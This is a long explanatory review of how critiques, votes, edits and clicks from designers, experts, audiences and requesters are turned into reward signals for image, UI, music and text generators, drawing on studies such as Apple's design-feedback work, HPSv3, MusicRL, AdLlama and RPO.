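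The 21 designers worked at a large technology company and had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each used four interfaces in random order, spending 10.5 minutes on each. In the voting interface, they saw two screens for the same description and chose the better design or, if both were poor, the better starting point for repairs. In the commenting interface, they typed a list of criticisms of one screen. In the marking interface, which the study calls sketching, they drew boxes or points on the screen and attached a short comment to each. In the editing interface, they changed the screen themselves in a design program, after software had converted the web code into an editable file.

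The designers estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like editing, 26% each on tasks like commenting and marking, and 9% on tasks like ranking. Voting was therefore the least familiar of the four methods, but by far the fastest.

| Form | Screens or pairs | Average time for each | Independent raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
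| Marks with short comments | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Edits | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% |

(The times follow from the counts and the 10.5 minutes that each designer spent on each form.)

Marking was quicker than commenting and produced more remarks per screen (2.7 against 1.9). A designer who can draw a box around a button doesn't have to describe which button it is, and remarks made with marks were about half as long and more specific. "Make this text larger" was typical of marks, while comments more often concerned the whole screen, for example its poor information hierarchy.

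Each vote was already a preference pair. For an edit, the researchers paired the edited screen with the original. For comments, they gave a language model the screen's code and the designer's comments, had it rewrite the code, and treated the rewritten screen as the preferred one. They handled marks the same way, but matched each box to the part of the page it overlapped most and gave the model the code for that part along with the remark.

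This step used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the same language model that had designed the faulty screens. The labelling was also automatic, so a rewrite counted as an improvement even if the model had misunderstood the comment. The figures for comments therefore depend on how well this model applied them.

### How often independent raters agreed

Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, measured the quality of the pairs by making 695 choices between paired screens. They didn't know which form of feedback had produced a pair or which screen was supposed to be better. The last column of the table gives the share of choices that matched the designers' feedback, which for votes was no better than chance.

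Wu and colleagues use agreement as a stand-in for data quality, which is reasonable up to a point, but agreement also depends on how different the two screens are. The voting pairs came from the eight best screens for a description, so many must have been close calls, and the researchers expected lower agreement for this reason. An edited screen is the original plus several minutes of professional work, which raters ought to notice. The 49.2% agreement therefore shows that one expert's vote between two similar screens was almost useless for predicting another's, not that the designers voted carelessly.

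Differences in taste make this worse. *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of 12,000 comparisons of generated interface designs, describes earlier attempts to collect designers' ratings and rankings under written guidelines. These also gave a noisy training signal, because the guidelines left room for interpretation and the designers wanted different things. Designers can disagree about written criticism too. In another earlier project that Wu and colleagues describe, designers wrote critiques to a set rubric and then disagreed with many of the critiques, including some by other designers.

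The Apple researchers make a good argument that edits should suffer less from disagreement than votes. If the total cost is hard to find on a checkout screen, one designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an empty part of the screen. Their votes would conflict if they had to choose between these two solutions, but both edits improve on the original, so the reward model can learn from both.

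This works when the critics share an aim. Two people who both want the funfair to look desolate might drain the colour or remove the visitors, and the edits would be compatible. If one wants it desolate and the other nostalgic, one will cool the light and the other warm it, and their edits will conflict as badly as votes would.

A rough calculation combines agreement and quantity. If a label matches a second expert's choice with probability p, it carries 1 − H(p) bits about that choice. That is almost zero for a vote, 0.015 bits for a commented screen, 0.054 for a marked one and 0.21 for an edit. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives totals of about 0.2 bits for votes, 2 for comments, 10 for marks and 13 for edits. On this measure, 64 edits provided slightly more information than 181 marks and far more than 1,063 votes.

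The total for votes is uncertain, however. If the raters' choices were spread evenly over the four forms, the margin of error is about 7 points for votes, comments and marks, and about 6 for edits. At 56% agreement, which is within the margin for votes, the total for votes would be about 11 bits, comparable to the total for marks. Given these margins, the gap between comments and marks could also be due to chance, but the lead of edits over marks is probably real.

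### Training on each kind of feedback

Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss they used a margin loss:

loss = max( 0, s₋ − s₊ + m )

Here s₊ is the reward model's score for the preferred screen, s₋ is its score for the rejected one, and m is a margin set at 0.01. If the preferred screen scores 0.30 and the rejected one 0.28, the lead exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.03. This loss stops pushing the scores apart once the preferred screen leads by the margin, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing, though ever more weakly.

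All the reward models started from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human preferences. About half of the training pairs for each model came from the designers. The other half, which included poor screens the designers hadn't seen, were labeled using UIClip's scores. Every reward model trained for 100 steps on batches of 32 pairs, so by a rough count its training used each edit about 25 times and each vote once or twice. Longer training on the votes might have helped, but because the labels were so noisy, it might just as well have hurt.

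The generator then wrote about 400,000 new screens, 32 for each description. The researchers paired the highest-scoring screen for each description with a random one of the others, and trained the generator to favour the higher scorer. The designers' edited screens were not used at this stage, and affected the generator only by changing which of its own screens scored highest. So although an edit can show work that the generator would never make, this experiment didn't test whether training on such work would extend what the generator does.

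The comparison covered six models: the original generator, a version trained with plain UIClip as the reward, and one version for each form of feedback. The six judges saw pairs of screens made from the same description, without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better design in each pair. They made 405 judgements over 210 new descriptions.

Training with plain UIClip already improved on the original generator. Marks gave the best model overall, and edits also beat the original. The models trained on comments and votes did worse than the original, with votes last, but neither drop was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues write that training on votes degraded the generator, but it is safer to conclude that more than a thousand votes had no measurable effect. In the same amount of time, designers produced 64 edits or 181 marked screens, and both improved the generator.

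Marks did slightly better than edits despite their lower agreement. The researchers suggest that having almost three times as many examples made up for the extra noise. That may be so, but this gap wasn't significant either, and we would expect similar results from the two based on the rough calculation above.

The comparison was small, with only about 27 judgements for each pair of models, and the judges were again six members of the research team. They judged blind, which should have kept them from favouring a method on purpose, but the agreement figures also measure how well each form of feedback matched the taste of researchers on the team. Training on the forms that matched it best might well have produced screens that these researchers preferred. Outside designers, or the people who use such apps, might have ranked the models differently.

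The judges also chose the better design, not the one closest to what somebody had in mind. An app screen can be excellent and still have the wrong mood, so the study offers only indirect evidence about models misreading what someone wanted. The result for comments may also be out of date, because Wu and colleagues expect stronger language models to apply comments better. Their reward model trained on marks also improved two other generators from the same family, so its effect was not limited to the generator whose screens the designers had marked.

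### When more detailed feedback made a worse reward model

In a study of image generators, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found no such advantage for detailed feedback. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* compared a single overall score for each picture (coarse feedback) with separate scores for qualities such as brightness or distortion (fine-grained feedback). The researchers had expected the separate scores to help, especially when examples were few.

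One study used about 5,000 pictures from early image generators. Nine people had rated each picture from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a particular purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score. The fine-grained labels came from automatic systems rather than people. PaLI, a vision-language model, answered questions about whether each picture was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. A second system checked whether the picture matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the request.

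The coarse reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. The fine-grained ones first predicted the separate qualities, then combined these predictions into an overall score with a fixed weight for each quality. This second stage also trained on the human ratings, so both kinds of reward model had the same target.

The coarse reward model predicted the ratings of new pictures better, even with the same number of training pictures. Its advantage was larger with a fixed budget, because the researchers assumed that every score costs the same. 1,200 scores can cover 1,200 pictures with one overall score each, or only 100 pictures with 12 separate scores each. But none of the reward models was very good. The results that Collins and colleagues plot all lie between 0.54 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

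Detailed feedback took less time than assumed. In a later part of the study, people compared pictures either overall or on one quality at a time. An overall comparison took 53 seconds on average. Comparing distortion took 56 seconds, but the other qualities took between 13 and 24 seconds each. All eight together took about 186 seconds, which is three and a half times as long as one overall judgement, not the eight times assumed. This narrows the gap in time, but it doesn't explain why the coarse model also did better with equal numbers of pictures.

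That later part tested how well reward models pick pictures for people to see. Another image generator made new pictures, and the researchers selected 194 pairs on which the coarse model and the most detailed fine-grained model clearly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the coarse model's choice in 25.6% of judgements and the fine-grained model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%. So although the coarse model was better at predicting ratings, it wasn't better at choosing pictures that people liked. Nobody retrained a generator in either experiment, and picking from finished pictures is only a rough substitute for retraining.

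People were even less sure about some of the separate qualities. In 98.6% of judgements they couldn't say which picture was funnier, and in 62.5% they couldn't say which was more captivating. Asking every critic about such qualities would produce a lot of data that isn't very informative.

### When detailed feedback helped

Collins and colleagues didn't know which qualities people had in mind when they rated the pictures, so they built a second test with known criteria. They replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that classified each picture as good or bad by checking three of PaLI's labels in turn: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic.

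This time, a reward model that learned those three qualities separately beat the coarse one. Adding the other qualities made little difference. A reward model that learned only the qualities missing from the rule did much worse.

The right qualities were almost certain to have an advantage here, because PaLI supplied the labels for both training and evaluation. The collapse with the wrong qualities is more useful because it suggests that detailed feedback on irrelevant qualities can be worse than no detail, at least when the reward model has to form its overall score from those qualities alone.

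The two-stage design also gives brightness the same weight for every request, which is a problem for anyone concerned with aesthetic intent. Brightness suits a carnival poster but not the desolate funfair, and a fixed weight has to treat it as good in both or bad in both. The separate check on adjectives could compensate only if it recognised whether a picture looks desolate. Collins and colleagues note that someone may want photorealistic owls for a presentation and less realistic ones for a fun T-shirt, but they removed this kind of difference from their data by averaging the ratings over different uses.

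### What could reconcile the two studies

The most important difference is probably who decided what to criticise. Apple's designers looked at a screen and wrote about whatever was wrong with it. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, the researchers fixed a list of qualities in advance, and a model scored every picture on all of them. Most pictures aren't meant to be funny, so a funniness score is little help in judging whether they succeed. A critic who complains about the warm light in the funfair picture has already picked out a quality that matters for that request. The artificial rule showed how much depends on having the right qualities, and open-ended criticism is one way to find them.

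Each screen that was commented on, marked or edited also led to a second version, in which a person or a program had tried to repair the fault. Scores for brightness and distortion describe existing pictures without adding an example of a better one.

The coarse feedback in the two studies also differed greatly in quality. Collins and colleagues averaged nine ratings per picture, which cuts the random variation between raters to about a third if their errors are independent. Apple collected one vote per pair of screens, and the screens were often close in quality. Votes might have done better if several designers had judged each pair, although at nine votes per pair, the same amount of time would have covered only about 118 pairs.

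The studies also used different tests. Collins and colleagues mainly tested how well a reward model predicted average ratings, the kind of data the coarse model was trained on directly. Apple's judges compared the outputs of retrained generators. A reward model can be mediocre at predicting ratings and still be useful for retraining a generator, and the 194 pairs are slight evidence of this.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The studies also used different media, but their findings don't contradict each other. Together they support letting critics choose what to criticise, and give little support for making every critic fill in a long list of scores.

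### A rule for choosing

The choice should start with how often the generator already gets the request right, which can be estimated from the batch of pictures from the earlier checks. Only a pair with one right and one wrong picture directly shows the difference between them. If the generator succeeds with probability p, a random pair is useful in this way with probability 2p(1 − p). At 3 successes in 20, about a quarter of pairs qualify, and at the Apple designers' speed of 12 seconds per vote, each useful pair takes about 49 seconds. At 1 success in 100, it takes more than ten minutes, enough time for a designer to make three edits.

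With those timings, votes produce useful pairs faster than marks when the generator succeeds more than about once in 11 attempts, and faster than edits when it succeeds more than about once in 32. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from app screens, assume that every mark leads to a successful repair, and ignore the accidental differences that make a vote harder to learn from. They still show why votes can work well for a mild bias but badly for a severe one.

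**Votes** are a good choice if the generator clears the threshold and the voters agree. Two critics can test their agreement by voting separately on the same 100 pairs, which takes about 20 minutes each. If they agree on only about 50, collecting thousands more votes is unlikely to help. If they agree on 70 or more, votes are probably the cheapest option.

**Marks with short comments** are a good choice when the right work is rare and critics can point to what is wrong. They are the best default for pictures and designs, since marks take about a third as long as edits and led to at least as good a generator in Apple's study. The method needs a model that can carry out the repairs.

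**Edits** are the best choice when critics can make them quickly, as they usually can with prose, when no model can make the repair, or when the amount of change matters. For example, the comment "greyer" could mean slightly overcast or almost black and white. A few dozen edits may be enough to be useful.

**Comments alone** suit faults that have no location, such as the mood of a whole picture or the pace of a story. Many misreadings are of this kind, but comments did poorly in the one direct comparison. The model that applied them may well have been the cause, so it makes sense to test how well a model applies comments before collecting many. Separate scores for named qualities are worth adding only if critics have already shown, in their own words, that those qualities matter for the request.

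Whenever a model carries out the repair, the critic should see the result next to the original and choose which is closer to what they meant. Apple's method did not include this step. The check takes one more vote, about 12 seconds, and keeps repairs based on a misunderstood comment from entering the training data as improvements.

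## Choosing whose judgement to train on

Only the person who requested a picture can say whether a repair brings it closer to what they meant. Most people who judge a generator's work are experts in the craft or members of an audience, and had no part in the request. A photographer looking at the sunlit funfair can see that the shadows fall in two directions, but would have to guess whether the warm light was a mistake, because only the person who asked for the picture knows that they wanted it to feel desolate. An audience's reactions can show whether the picture moves people or sells tickets, but not whether it matches what that person wanted.

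### What designers agree on

For the dataset *UICrit*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) hired seven designers to criticise 983 screens from Android apps. For each fault, a designer drew a box around the affected area and wrote what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it. The designers also checked comments by Google's Gemini model and rejected 87% of them. The dataset's 3,059 critiques include 776 Gemini comments that a designer accepted, though two thirds of those repeated a point the designer had already raised.

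The critiques cover layout, colour contrast, legibility, the usability of buttons, and how easily people can tell what things are for. They mostly point out faults of craft, which a trained person can find without asking what the app's makers intended. The designers worked from published guidelines, which would have steered them towards such faults. Before criticising a screen, each designer wrote down what they took its purpose to be. The purpose of a login page is easy to guess, but the intended mood of a picture is much harder to guess.

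Six other design experts then rated 60 critiques of six screens as valid, partly valid or invalid. Duan and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' kappa was 0.29, where 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If the experts had used the three ratings equally often, two of them would have given the same rating about 53% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their agreement was higher, at 0.55, when they ranked whole sets of critiques from best to worst.

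The 0.29 is only a rough guide to how far designers accept one another's criticism, because Gemini wrote 43 of the 60 critiques. The human critiques scored much higher, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 1 means valid and 0.5 means partly valid. The original dataset also cannot show whether two designers would independently find the same faults, because only one designer reviewed each screen. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) describes a version with three designers per screen and 11,344 critiques, which would allow that comparison.

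### Using artists to choose the raters

Experts can also set a standard for choosing other raters. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures for *HPSv3*, the reward model that did so badly on Guo and colleagues' requests for unattractive pictures. Prospective raters then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs taken from the 600.

Someone who guessed would pass this test about once in 170 attempts. Someone who matched the artists 65% of the time, roughly the rate at which ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other, would pass about 12% of the time. The test therefore excludes careless raters, but also most attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'.

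Ma and colleagues used a second filter to remove pairs on which the raters disagreed. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and they give the agreement threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another. If agreement means the share of votes, nine raters would have to be unanimous under either threshold. With nine raters, a pair on which 95% of people agree would have about a 63% chance of being kept, and one on which 75% agree would have about an 8% chance.

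Average agreement was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset, which Ma and colleagues present as a sign of reliability. They are right about plain errors, but people agree most readily when one picture is better made, and are more likely to disagree when choosing between a bleak picture and a pretty one. If so, the filter removed many of the pairs from which the reward model could have learned when a bleak picture is the right choice. This might help explain HPSv3's results on Guo and colleagues' tests, but checking it would require training a reward model on the discarded pairs.

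The filters did not apply to the data from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its labels came from users picking their favourite among the pictures made for their own request. HPSv3 therefore learned a single score from both raters who had passed the artists' test and users who knew what they had asked for.

### When disagreement is noise

Discarding split votes makes sense if the split is noise, as when two pictures are nearly identical or raters are tired. It loses useful information if the raters want different things and each would make the same choice again.

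Repeat votes can separate the two cases. Suppose each person has their own probability p of choosing the grey funfair over the golden one. On average,

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across people, a measure of how much they differ. If everyone is undecided, with p at 0.5, people match their own earlier vote 50% of the time and match each other 50% of the time, so the difference is zero. Now suppose half the people choose grey nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. Two random people still agree only 50% of the time, but each person repeats their own vote 82% of the time. The 32-point gap is taste.

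When each critic votes only once on a pair, the votes don't show whether critics disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them missed something. A project can find out with little extra work by asking critics to judge a few dozen pairs again, after long enough to forget their first answers. Written reasons also help. If one critic writes "too warm" and another writes "not warm enough", their tastes differ, whereas a critic who missed a crooked horizon will usually accept the point when someone else raises it.

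HPSv3 handles disagreement in a third way, by predicting a range of plausible scores for each picture, with an average μ and a spread σ. It then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both pictures' ranges. With average scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the first picture's chance of being preferred is 0.69 if the scores are exact, but about 0.65 if each has a spread of 1. This stops the reward model from being too confident about close calls. Like the plain Bradley–Terry model, though, it can't represent two groups with firm but opposing preferences.

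### Listeners' votes on music

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is an early large-scale example of training on an audience's judgement. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey of the field, credits it with the largest known dataset of human preferences for generated music. Members of the public typed a request into a website, or picked a suggested one, then heard two 20-second clips from the generator MusicLM and could give one a trophy. The researchers gave no instructions on how to choose because they wanted people's overall taste. After removing votes from people who hadn't listened to both clips, they had 300,000 preference pairs.

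They then trained several versions of MusicLM. One used a reward model fitted to the users' votes. Another used two automatic scores, one for how well the music matched the request and one for sound quality. The sound quality score came from a model trained on paid raters' scores. A third version trained on the automatic scores first and then on the users' votes.

Selected raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied music compared the versions on 101 new requests. Excluding ties, they preferred the user-trained version over the original in 74% of comparisons, the version trained on automatic scores over the original in 83%, and the combined version over the original in 87%. When compared directly, the first two did about equally well, and the combined version beat both. Users' votes therefore contributed something that the automatic scores missed. The test may understate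 this contribution because, as Cideron and colleagues point out, the raters were not the users whose votes had shaped the model.

The pooled votes from 300,000 requests mostly measured what people like to hear and were a poor guide to whether the music matched the request. A reward model that wasn't given the request predicted the votes about as well as one that was. The clip with the better automatic match score won only 51.6% of the time, and training on the votes slightly lowered that score. This is surprising, because the voters had chosen the requests themselves. Part of the reason may be that both clips came from the same generator and the same request, so they often matched it about equally well. The automatic score may also miss much of what people mean by a match.

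The votes were noisy as well. The reward model predicted 60% of held-back choices, and the researchers also agreed with the users' choices 60% of the time on 156 pairs.

### Clicks on advertisements

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model trained on people's clicks instead of their opinions. Before Meta offered advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text, many had tested several versions of an ad with the same picture and target audience, so the researchers could pair ads that differed in little except their text. They treated the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the preferred one, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs, and used it to train AdLlama. They also penalised length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

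For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers used either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the reported standard error, the true relative difference could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the result reflects how they used the tool as well as the text the model wrote.

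When an ad's purpose is to get clicks, the audience's behaviour measures success almost directly, but it is a poor measure of style. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, note that their model wasn't trained to be creative or to keep to the advertiser's preferred tone, and that these goals might conflict with performance. For example, an advertiser who wanted a dignified tone could get a punchy question because it attracts more clicks.

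Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions better. The researchers propose that a future reward could weight each text's click-through rate by the chance that an advertiser would select it, so that the reward reflects both the audience's response and the advertiser's approval.

Trophies and clicks are not critiques, because they don't come with reasons. Someone who skips a funfair poster might find it too gloomy or might dislike funfairs. A written review could include the reason, but neither MusicRL nor AdLlama was trained on reviews.

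### Where expert and general readers part

Audiences can supply critiques on a large scale when researchers ask for them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 516 college-educated general readers and 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes to choose between passages and explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers used the explanations partly to catch careless readers, and did not train a model on them.

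The study uses the same design as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's work on imitation, with many more general readers. Writers and models got the same brief for each passage: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. In the first round, three models from 2024 worked from the brief alone. The second round used versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the books of one of 30 living authors. Readers didn't know which passages people had written. They judged which passage was better written and, with the author's real passage in front of them, which was closer to the author's style.

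The table gives odds ratios, where values above 1 favour AI. In a choice between two passages, this kind of odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. The percentages, calculated from the first-round odds ratios, show how often readers chose the AI passage.

| AI version | Question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief alone | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
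| Brief alone | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

In the first round, training on experts' votes for better writing would have pushed the model away from its usual prose, while training on general readers' votes would have pushed it further towards that prose. Experts tended to mark down passages that were more recognisable to an AI detector, but general readers did not. The density of clichés explained part of the link between experts' choices and recognisability. This fits the idea that experts notice craft faults that the public tolerates. But the experts had also written the human passages (though they never judged their own), and they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach.

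Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. In the first round, kappa for better writing was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, which is close to chance. The general readers' lean towards AI was still statistically very clear, because thousands of votes can establish even a small average lean. If every reader picks the AI passage 57% of the time, two readers will agree only 51% of the time, and knowing the average lean is almost no help in predicting what any one reader will choose.

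After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, so developers don't always have to choose between the two groups' judgements. But the improvement came from training on the authors' books rather than on feedback, so the study doesn't show that critiques could achieve the same.

A cruder comparison comes from app design, where Duan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between their designers' ratings of a screen and the public's rating of the app in Google's store. The public was also rating speed, price and the number of adverts, so this isn't strong evidence that designers and the public have different taste. It does show that an overall audience score may be a poor measure of design.

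### Comments from the person who asked

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around one person's comments. The user looks through about 50 pictures in varied styles and writes freely about what they like or dislike in some of them. Eight comments can be enough. A vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors". To train this model, the researchers had GPT-4 write comments for 5,000 invented people with random tastes.

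The generator, Stable Diffusion, stays as it was. The system changes the numerical form (the embedding) of each request before the generator uses it:

p = E(request) + β · ( E(liked) − E(disliked) )

E converts text into an embedding, p is the embedding that the generator receives, and β is a slider that the user normally sets between 0 and 1. At 0 the comments have no effect. The system also uses the two lists to steer each denoising step.

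Twenty users tested the system on up to 15 requests each, ranking eight pictures per request by how much they liked them. When one picture was personalised to the user's taste and the other seven had no personalisation, users ranked their own picture first 86.1% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, though it may have benefited from standing out. When the other seven were personalised to other users' tastes, users ranked their own first 65.4% of the time, which is better evidence that the system had learned something about the individual.

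Salehi and colleagues also compared other ways of using feedback and illustrated them with one user's results. A method based on likes and dislikes drifted towards vivid, realistic pictures, although this user disliked both qualities. Retraining Stable Diffusion on the user's attributes made the pictures more personal but lowered their quality, and repeating this for every user would be expensive.

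ViPer learns a person's general taste, not what they want in a particular picture. The term after β is the same for every request, so if someone loves warm pastels, the system will add some warmth to their desolate funfair too. The slider only controls how much warmth it adds. The test measured which pictures people liked, not which fitted the request, so it couldn't detect this problem. To correct a misread request, the system needs a comment about the funfair picture itself.

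### Training on one deliberate taste

Some developers choose a single taste instead of averaging many. Krea, an image-generation company, worked with Black Forest Labs on Flux Krea, which did best in its family on Guo and colleagues' requests for unattractive images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model's announcement, calls it "opinionated" and says that it avoids the oversaturated look of AI pictures.

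The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's reasoning that large and varied data help with goals that have a right answer, such as anatomy or legible text. For aesthetics, Krea considers it a mistake to tune a model on everyone's preferences at once, because the tastes blend into an average that nobody wants.

These are a company's claims about its own product, but the distinction is useful. People agree that a hand shouldn't have six fingers, so pooling their judgements about hands does little harm. Pooling can do a lot of harm where tastes differ, as they do over warm light. Training on a single art direction avoids blending tastes, but it helps a user only if they share that taste or the model will depart from it on request. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe later Krea models designed for a wide range of aesthetics and for user control.

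### Averaging, grouping or listening to one person

Suppose three quarters of voters choose the golden funfair nine times in ten, and the other quarter choose the grey one nine times in ten. The golden picture wins 70% of the votes, so a reward model that averages over all voters scores it about 0.85 higher than the grey one and recommends it to everyone. Its recommendation matches 70% of choices overall, but only 10% of the choices of people who like the grey one.

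Training a separate reward model for each group raises the match to 90% for everyone, but someone has to decide which group each user belongs to. If a quarter of users are put in the wrong group, the match falls to 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), the same as with a single reward model. The smaller group's model also has only a quarter of the votes to learn from.

Separate models therefore suit groups that are easy to identify and whose members agree. Expert readers in the passage study nearly fit this description, with kappa between 0.41 and 0.67 across both rounds. General readers' kappa never rose above 0.26, so a reward model for "the public" would learn a slight average preference, although the public may contain smaller groups with stronger preferences.

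Conditioning on the individual means giving the model that person's comments as an extra input. This doesn't require dividing people into groups, and even a few comments can help a lot because the model has already learned from other people what words like "gloomy" mean. The comments should concern the current request wherever possible, because a person's taste changes from one job to the next. A photographer who shoots cheerful weddings may want the funfair to look abandoned.

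The best way to correct misreadings is to get different kinds of critique from different people. Experts' critiques of craft can be pooled across requests, since a crooked horizon or a muddled sentence is a fault in most of them. Critiques of style and mood should come from the person who made the request and stay attached to it, so that "too warm" doesn't become a general rule against warmth. Audience votes and clicks are worth training on when the requested work is meant to affect an audience, as an ad is. Otherwise they are more useful for checking that the work still appeals to someone.

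Developers often can't reach the original requester for every training example. An expert can stand in if they have the requester's written description of how the work should look and feel, such as the list of overcast light, washed-out colour and a closed ride from the earlier checks. Without it, a photographer may well mark the washed-out colour as a fault. The evidence that a stated target makes experts agree more is mixed. In the first round of the passage study, experts agreed more when judging closeness to a real passage than when judging quality (kappa of 0.58 against 0.41), but in the second round they agreed less (0.54 against 0.67).

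## Turning critiques into a training signal

Training changes a generator by adjusting its numerical parameters, so a written comment has no effect until someone converts it into a work to imitate, a comparison, a score or labels on particular words. Each conversion keeps only part of the critique. The earlier comment on the golden-hour picture was "The light is too warm, and it should look as if nobody has been here for months." The table shows five ways to use such a comment and what each tends to lose.

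| Route | What the critique becomes | What training does with it | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | An improved version of the work | Makes the improved version more likely | The comment and the original |
| Revise and compare | A preference pair | Makes the improved version more likely relative to the original | The reason |
| Predict the marks | Regions, words and separate scores | Teaches a reward model to predict them | How to repair the fault |
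| Write a rubric | Criteria for a judge model | Rewards work that meets the criteria | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Use the text directly | A signal for each word | Adjusts each word separately | Often, faults that have no location |

### Revise and imitate

The most direct method is to have a model revise the work, then train the generator on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this with summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. A language model wrote the summaries, and paid annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each in whatever words they liked. The same model then wrote five revisions of each summary with the comment in view. To choose between them, the researchers asked the model several yes-or-no questions about each revision, such as whether it had taken up the comment, and kept the one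 with the highest average probability of "yes". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. For a request x and a chosen revision y′, the loss is

loss = −log π(y′ | x)

where π(y′ | x) is again the probability that the generator produces y′ given x.

Scheurer and colleagues derive this loss from a more ambitious aim, a generator whose probability of producing a summary rises exponentially with the summary's quality. Nobody can sample from that generator, so they use the revisions. They assume that good comments make every revision an equally good sample, then keep only the one that scores best. The assumption is weak if the reviser has the same tendencies as the generator.

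The generator is trained to write the improved version from the request alone, and neither the comment nor the original appears in the loss. Every word of the improved version counts equally. If the reviser changes 6 words of a 48-word summary, the other 42 also contribute to the loss, although nobody complained about them.

Annotators also checked whether the revisions fixed the main problem the comment raised. A randomly chosen revision fixed it 49.6% of the time, and the revision the model selected fixed it 57.4% of the time. When the model revised without seeing the comment, it still fixed the problem 30.8% of the time, so seeing the comment raised the rate for a random revision by only about 19 percentage points.

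A revision can win approval for reasons unrelated to the critique. The selected revisions beat the original summary in 69.1% of comparisons, but ignoring ties, at least one in nine must have been better than the original without fixing the main point. On a smaller set, the selected revision beat a random one 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time.

Fine-tuning improved the generators only slightly. People preferred summaries from the generator trained on 5,000 revisions over human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the one trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for the one trained on unrevised summaries. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Using a reward model trained on votes to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model worked better than any of this fine-tuning. When the reward model instead picked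 from 64 summaries by the generator trained on revisions, the figure was 50.8% in a separate evaluation, so votes and comments seem to have helped in different ways.

This approach requires a model that can revise work by following a comment. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier report on the same method, found that only the largest models could do this well enough to be useful. In the 2023 version of the test, models had to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest models produced exactly the right sentence 36% to 39% of the time, and the smaller ones at most 8%. Current models would presumably do much better. But comments on summaries are usually about something definite, such as a missing fact, while a comment like "nobody has been here for months" leaves far more to interpretation.

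### Revise and compare

The original work is also useful as an example of what to avoid. A preference pair with the revision as the preferred example and the original as the rejected one can be used directly for DPO. Apple's researchers converted their designers' comments and sketches into pairs this way.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RPO, which automates the whole process for pictures, including the critique. A vision-language model, LLaVA-Critic, describes how a picture departs from its prompt, and a second model turns this description into short editing instructions. An image editor applies them, a reward model ranks the edited picture against the original, and the generator trains on the resulting pair with Diffusion-DPO.

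The researchers found that existing editors often replaced the picture with a different one, which might score higher but was no longer a correction of the original. They therefore used ControlNet, which steers an image generator with an extra input picture, in this case the original. This keeps most of the picture unchanged, so the original and the edited version differ mainly where the instructions apply. Adding the original request to the instructions also improved the edits.

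GPT-4o wrote much better editing instructions when it had LLaVA-Critic's assessment of what was wrong with the picture than when it worked directly from the picture and the request. It did worst when it first wrote its own assessment. The comparison uses the average scores that reward models gave the edited pictures.

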